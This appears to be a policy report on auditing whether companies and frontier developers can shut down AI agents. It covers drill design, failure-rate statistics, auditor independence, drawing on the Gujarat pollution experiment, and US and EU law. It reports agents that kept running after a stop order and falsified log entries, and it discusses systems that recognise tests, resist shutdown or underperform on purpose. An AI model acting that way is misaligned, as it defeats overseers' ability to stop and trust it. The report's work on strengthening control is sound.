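The audit would start with an announced drill. Everyone knows when it will happen, so it tests only whether the cutoff works and whether using it breaks anything else. Once the company has passed, the auditor can plant a fault without warning at an hour she chooses, which also tests whether staff detect the problem and decide to stop the system. If the company takes five minutes in the announced drill and 95 in the unannounced one, the cutoff works and the extra 90 minutes are due to the people or the monitoring.

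Agents that work together need a separate shutdown test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and ceased all activity. It argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, and should give agents no access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey. The July attack supports testing agents as a team, since about 700 agents that were supposed to work separately took part in it.

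The best feature of the proposal is that it checks access and activity separately, because an agent that has lost its login may still be working on files it has downloaded, and an inactive agent may still have a valid login. But a stand-down drill begins with the order to stop, so it does not test detection. A test before deployment also cannot cover the tools and logins that an agent gains later.

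In a drill with several agents, the auditor could let one agent hand a task to a second, stop the first, and see whether the second finishes it. She should also check whether any program restarts agents automatically when they crash. Such programs are common because they keep services running, and they can undo a stop within seconds.

Backup arrangements can cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether American authorities could stop a rogue AI system by cutting its electricity. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. Similarly, a deployer may have software that switches to a second model provider when the first is unavailable. If staff cut off the first provider to stop the agent, the agent keeps running on the second.

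The auditor can test this with a supplier-outage drill, in which the company blocks its main model provider and she watches what its agents do. She then repeats the drill with the company's login service unavailable, because staff may need that service to revoke access. The SANS Institute also asks whether a company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process evidence during an incident. Without that capacity, a company that uses AI to investigate alerts could lose that tool during the emergency.

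### Evidence that the agent can't edit

A dashboard may show "stopped" when somebody has only sent the command. The SANS Institute asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could say only that they had found no evidence of tampering. An auditor confirming a halt must likewise establish whether they can prove that the agents stopped, or have only found no evidence that they are still running. The agents' records may not be enough to prove it, because the July investigators found falsified entries in some of them.

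Better evidence comes from systems that the agent can't write to. The bank's records show whether payment instructions are still arriving. The model provider's usage records show whether the agent's account is still requesting text. One specialist quoted by IT Brew favours sending agents' traffic through a gateway, where staff can inspect each request to a tool. The gateway's log would also be good evidence, provided that no agent has the gateway's password. The auditor can also have staff try the old credentials and record the refusal, which is stronger evidence than a lack of recent use.

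The auditor then has to decide how long to watch the agent. An agent that runs every night at two will look stopped all afternoon even if the shutdown failed. She should watch for longer than the longest gap between the agent's scheduled jobs. If the agent runs only once a month, she would have to inspect the scheduler or trigger the job by hand instead.

### What a run of successful drills proves

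Suppose the company passes every drill. If each drill has the same chance *p* of failing, and one result doesn't affect another, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
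|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five successful drills are therefore compatible with a stop that fails nearly half the time. A company that drills monthly needs nearly five years to complete 59 drills, and by then it will have replaced the agents several times. One failure in ten drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 39%.

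Even these bounds are too optimistic, because real drills are not fully independent. The same engineers follow the same procedure on similar agents, so a gap in the procedure affects every drill. A rough correction treats related drills as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of drills in each group, and *r* is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. Suppose a company runs 60 drills, five on each of twelve agents, and *r* is 0.5. The effective number of drills is 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 5%. Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI shutdowns, but an auditor would learn more from five extra drills on a new agent than from five more on the same one.

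A drill that stops 60 agents at once gives 60 results on whether revocation works, but only one on whether anybody noticed the fault and agreed to act. The company can budget for these two kinds of test separately. Software can create and revoke hundreds of test logins overnight, after every update, at little cost. Drills that involve people are expensive, so the company should vary the faults, agents, hours and staff as much as possible.

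Auditors can't realistically run enough drills to show that a shutdown fails less than 1% of the time. Drills are much better at finding failures, because a single drill that leaves 29 agents running is enough to show that the shutdown can fail.

### Re-testing, and what the opinion should say

After a failed drill, the company fixes the problem and the auditor has to run the drill again. The Cloud Security Alliance's developer guidelines include this step for models, telling auditors to verify that the developer re-tested them after repairs, including under adversarial conditions where that applies. The guidelines also tell auditors to check that the developer's policies specify which changes trigger a new audit, such as retraining or a shift in how people use the model.

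AI systems change too often for a full audit after every change. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification" for frontier developers. The certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the auditor flags or downgrades it when one of them changes. For the payment company, a new model could trigger an automatic test of the logins that day and a drill within the month, and the certificate would show "under review" until both were done.

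The auditor ends by writing an opinion. For the company with 200 agents, it might read:

"In our opinion, the company could not stop all its AI agents within fifteen minutes of an alert. In an unannounced drill on a Sunday night, it stopped 171 of an estimated 200 agents in thirteen minutes. Three of the 29 that kept running had banking credentials. We did not test agents run by suppliers, or what would happen if the login service failed. This opinion expires after six months, or earlier if the payment agents receive a new model, tool or login."

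This opinion is less convenient than a score of 72, but a customer can act on it. The exclusions are as useful as the findings, because a customer whose data sits with one of the suppliers learns that nobody has tested that supplier's agents. If the company had refused to let the auditor see its billing records, the auditor should report that in the opinion too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

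### What changes with a frontier developer

A frontier developer can be much harder to audit, since it may have thousands of short-lived test runs and a strong commercial interest in secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of such companies. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor itself.

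His proposal with Dreksler and others defines four AI Assurance Levels. They cover safety and security in general, so the last column below applies them to shutdown based on the access each level provides.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could establish about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company has a plan for the audited system and says that it works |
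| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Staff followed the plan in the alerts and drills that the auditors sampled |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Stops reach every model and major run, as auditors see when they happen |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company isn't hiding copies from the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, but guess that heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

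Level 1 is too weak to support a claim about shutdown. Auditors at that level take most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues accept that such audits can't detect gaps between documents and practice, which are the main thing a shutdown audit looks for. At level 2, auditors interview staff and read escalation logs, decision records and information on past incidents. At OpenAI, those records would probably have included the June alert.

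Level 2 auditors can still miss whatever they don't sample. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers a company's most visible system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. A developer might be able to stop its public model in two minutes but not know how to stop a research run with broader permissions. An auditor checking shutdown capability should therefore start with internal test runs, where the July attack began, and then move to the public product.

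The proposal introduces unannounced inspections only at level 4, to catch a company that is deliberately deceiving its auditors. An unannounced drill shows how honest staff react when they aren't ready, and it needs no special hardware or inspection team, so there is no good reason to wait until level 4 to run one.

Other proposals would place outsiders inside the company permanently. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would embed evaluators in frontier laboratories and has OpenAI's support. In California, a group of experts is considering whether to recommend a similar requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An embedded evaluator would have a great advantage over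 a visiting auditor in assessing shutdown, because she could watch how staff handle real alerts, including the many that don't lead to a stop, but she might also come to share her colleagues' view of what counts as normal.

Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that outside testing can change what companies do unless other tools back it up. The same doubt applies to a shutdown audit, because a developer could fail a drill and still release its next model on schedule. Managers could therefore also state, in the claim they sign at the start, what the company will do if it fails, for example that no agent will get new permissions until the company passes.

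### Objections to live drills

Many companies will object that stopping agents while they are working interrupts the business. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a shutdown with broader effects may cause more collateral damage and disruption, and that cutting power to one chip is very different from cutting it to a data centre. They are writing about real emergencies, but a live drill has the same effects while it lasts.

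A company can regularly stop single agents on the live system, stop a whole department's agents there during a quiet hour once or twice a year, and rehearse the broadest stops on a copy. A half-hour drill on a payment agent that handles 20 invoices an hour would delay ten invoices, and a clerk could process any urgent ones by hand. Tests on the copy give weaker evidence because it may lack the forgotten connections that cause trouble in the real system. The auditor should therefore state in the opinion which stops they saw only on the copy.

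Some agents, such as one that helps to route ambulances, may be too important to stop even briefly for a test. If a planned ten-minute stop at a quiet time would be intolerable, staff will also hesitate to order an unplanned one at a busy time. The company therefore needs a manual fallback before it runs a shutdown drill, and the auditor can test that fallback first.

Companies will also worry about confidentiality, because the auditor's inventory lists their weakest points, and knowing which agents survive a stop order would help an attacker. The auditor doesn't need to hold any credentials, since staff can revoke them while she watches. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" used in company mergers, which sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and publish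 a summary while giving the board the full report.

More technical protections are less mature. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems outside production. The company also has to give up some control. Brundage and colleagues want the testing environment to prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, and an unannounced drill is worth little if the on-call team can find the date in the auditor's calendar. The AI agents shouldn't be able to read the drill plan either.

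The hardest objection is that an AI agent, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently in it. More drills of the same kind don't help, since a system inclined to resist a stop could cooperate in all 299 of them, and the 1% bound wouldn't apply when it had a reason to resist.

Auditors can reduce the problem by giving most weight to stop points outside the model, which don't need the system's cooperation. They can also have people play an uncooperative agent, with the agent's access and a few days to try to keep working after the shutdown order. If skilled people can't get around the cutoff, a less capable system probably can't either, though this inference weakens as models overtake people at finding security flaws. At level 2 and above, Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests. None of these methods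 is conclusive, so auditors should state in any opinion on a frontier developer that it covers the control as tested and doesn't predict how a system would behave if it tried to avoid being stopped.

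## Who checks the auditor, and what does the law require?

The auditor who found 29 agents still running on a Sunday night has to report it in writing, even though the client chose her, pays her and can hire someone else next year. A less strict competitor might have tested fewer agents and found no problem. Some assessors also sell repairs, and if her firm had installed the cutoff, she would be judging her colleagues' work too.

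Evaluators of frontier AI already feel this pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Dependence on access also creates this pressure. The investigators who went to OpenAI in August took no payment but could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

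### What happened when Gujarat's plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent the regulator a report.

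Under the scheme, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

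The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half at random, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

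Where plants chose the auditor, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, plants couldn't replace their auditors and somebody might repeat the measurements, and the figure was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one set with its audits under the other.

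About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the group got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency will still win business, even with some repeat checks. If an outsider assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will still skip measurements. If auditors are paid more but not checked, they can still take payments on the side. A government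 that adopts only the cheapest change shouldn't expect the same result.

### Would it work for AI?

A regulator could copy all four parts for companies that deploy AI agents. It would assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that companies contribute to, and send a second team to repeat some of the drills unannounced. There are thousands of such companies, enough to make random assignment meaningful and to keep any auditor from depending on a single client.

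A drill is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. A factory's chimney is much the same ten days later, but a company that has just failed a drill will have started on repairs. If the second team finds fewer surviving agents than the auditor did, it therefore learns little about her accuracy, but if it finds many more, she needs to explain why. The second team should also rebuild her inventory from the original network and billing records, which the company can't change afterwards.

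Frontier developers fit the design less well because there are so few of them, and few organisations are competent to audit them. If a regulator repeats 20% of audits each year, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of having at least one audit repeated, while an auditor with two clients has a 36% chance. To put the same pressure on an auditor of frontier developers, the regulator would have to repeat nearly every audit, and it would need a second group of experts to do it.

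The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Accurate audits of shutdown capability might change very little if nobody who reads them can impose a penalty or refuse to buy. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Even so, Gujarat is a warning against relying on licences alone. A panel advising California's governor has proposed licensing AI auditors and revoking the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. It also suggests considering whether state officials should assign the evaluations, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat. But the panel seems to expect AI companies to keep paying their auditors, because it proposes a surcharge on those fees. CalMatters' list of the proposals also doesn't include repeat checks.

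### What the laws require of a stop

Assigning auditors to private companies requires legal authority, and there are few laws on stopping AI that auditors could check companies against. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement on stopping it. Some of these have little to do with emergencies. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, counts because it requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

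Only three of the seven, those from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system while it is running. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no institution to support it, would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order them to do so.

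For each of the forty, Perez's table shows who may order a stop and what it would halt, but it has no column for testing. The table below covers testing for the main American and European measures. The last two columns are separate because a company that tests its own stop may be too lenient.

| Measure | Status | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Must an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
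| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, but not yet applied to high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | The provider, under a general testing duty | Not under Article 14 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Apparently not | Only if the developer has promised it | The same |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with rules due in 2027 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
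| California panel's proposals | Not law in early December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | Not before an emergency | The government, after an emergency order |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No | No |

Article 14(4)(e), the source of the "stop" button that Perez complains about, requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it halts "in a safe state". High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and lending. The provider has to build the stop in and describe it in the instructions. The deployer must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority may operate the stop. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez points out that its chain of notifications never requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The Act's general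 duty to test high-risk systems covers the stop, but doesn't set a time limit or require a drill with the deployer's staff.

The duty can also fall on the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the payment company, because the Act doesn't list paying invoices as a high-risk use.

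The European Commission can require the developer of an underlying general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is strong, but the Commission can use it without knowing whether the developer is able to stop the model.

Illinois has gone furthest on outside audits. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier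 AI* (2026).

The auditor checks compliance, so the audit's scope depends on the developer's obligations. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it (DLA Piper, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Shutdown isn't among them, so a developer that leaves it out could get a clean report without ever having tried to shut down a model. If the framework promises quarterly shutdown drills, the auditor could check whether they took place, and the state's attorney general could fine the developer for missing them.

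Under the Illinois law, the developer also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that must be audited.

California has started by regulating the people who check AI systems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require developers to have a working shutdown mechanism.

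California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 for what appear to be the auditor rules. Newsom also asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and having an independent verification organisation keep checking that it works. The order doesn't require any developer to build a kill switch.

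Two months later, the panel recommended that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown. Wiblin strongly supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but notes that none of it is law. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin sees a court challenge as a bigger danger to the plan than Congress overriding it.

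If legislators adopt the plan, they will have to decide what "demonstrate" means. A developer could demonstrate a shutdown with a slide presentation, a rehearsed stop of one public model, or an unannounced drill that includes its internal test runs. Only the unannounced drill would have had much chance of exposing OpenAI's problems before July.

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez notes that it contains nothing about halting an AI system. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

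### A kill switch that nobody has to try

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, with one cosponsor. When Perez wrote in early October, the bill had gone to a subcommittee and had not become law. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

The bill covers companies that offer others access to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

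These four measures are better than a single button, but as introduced, the bill doesn't require a company to test any of them in advance or to let an outsider test them. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. When writing its rules, it might decide that "maintain" includes regular tests, but it wouldn't have to.

The department begins checking only after it issues an emergency order. If it determines that a serious incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review. This would provide excellent evidence, but too late to fix a switch that didn't work. EU trading firms,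 by contrast, must test their kill function every year.

Another clause weakens the incentive to test, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that finds a fault during a drill and repairs it. But a company that never holds drills may discover the fault only when the department orders a shutdown, and could then argue that its 30 days have just begun.

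The definition of a serious incident also has a gap. It includes an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the department had no power to intervene, and the department could have replied that agents on the open internet had left the test. It's unclear from the text who would be right.

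California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, specified that a shutdown had to cover a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. That would have included the leftover checkpoint that OpenAI's sweep missed. The new bill is less clear and says only "shut down such technology".

The bill sets fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million a day for violating the part on emergency orders. Even the lower maximum exceeds the daily AI revenue of the smallest company covered, roughly $1.4 million. A company can ask the department to reconsider an order, but the request doesn't suspend it.

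Fines this large give a company a strong reason to want a shutdown procedure that works. They have less effect on a company that wrongly believes its procedure already works, as Knight Capital's managers seem to have believed about their controls. Customers might not learn of the problem either, because the bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. A short amendment would fix much of this by requiring a yearly unannounced drill with an outside observer and letting the department publish the drill's stopping time and coverage.

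### Who pays for a wrong opinion?

Suppose an auditor reports that the payment company can stop all its agents within fifteen minutes, but a month later an agent runs for three hours and pays a customer's money to strangers. None of the measures above appears to specify what the auditor would owe anyone. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of Illinois's law, so a misled customer would probably have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law.

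The payment company has a contract with the auditor and could sue for careless work, though such contracts often cap the damages. The customer's position is weaker. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the books of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on them. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to the lender for mere negligence, because otherwise they might owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of. It did allow a claim for fraud. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on the accounts when buying its shares. Many American states now allow negligence claims by a small group of readers who the auditor knew would rely on the opinion. A customer that intends to rely on a shutdown audit should therefore ask the auditor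 to name it as an addressee of the opinion.

People who never read the audit opinion are in the weakest position to recover losses from the auditor. Hugging Face had no reason to read an audit of OpenAI before July, so even if one had existed, it would have had little hope of doing so. The developer is the more obvious party to sue. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks that its agents had carried out.

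A failed stop doesn't prove that the auditor was careless. She may have run a dozen proper drills and missed a fault that appears once in twenty. A court would ask whether she did the work a competent auditor would have done, which is difficult to judge while there is no accepted standard for a shutdown audit. An opinion that lists which agents she tested, when, and what she left out protects both her and the reader. A readiness score of 72 protects its seller even more, because no accident can disprove a score that doesn't specify what will stop or how quickly.

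Liability deters a false opinion only if the auditor sees a real chance of getting caught. Suppose that failing a client honestly would lose the auditor $500,000 a year in fees, and that a false pass has a 20% chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to outweigh a year's lost fees. If the contract caps damages at one year's fee, the expected cost of a false pass is only $100,000. Raising the penalty enough could drive small, competent auditors out of the market, since a single AI incident might cost more than such a firm is worth. Raising the chance of discovery is probably cheaper. Gujarat's auditors had always risked losing their certification, but that did little to keep them honest until someone repeated their measurements.
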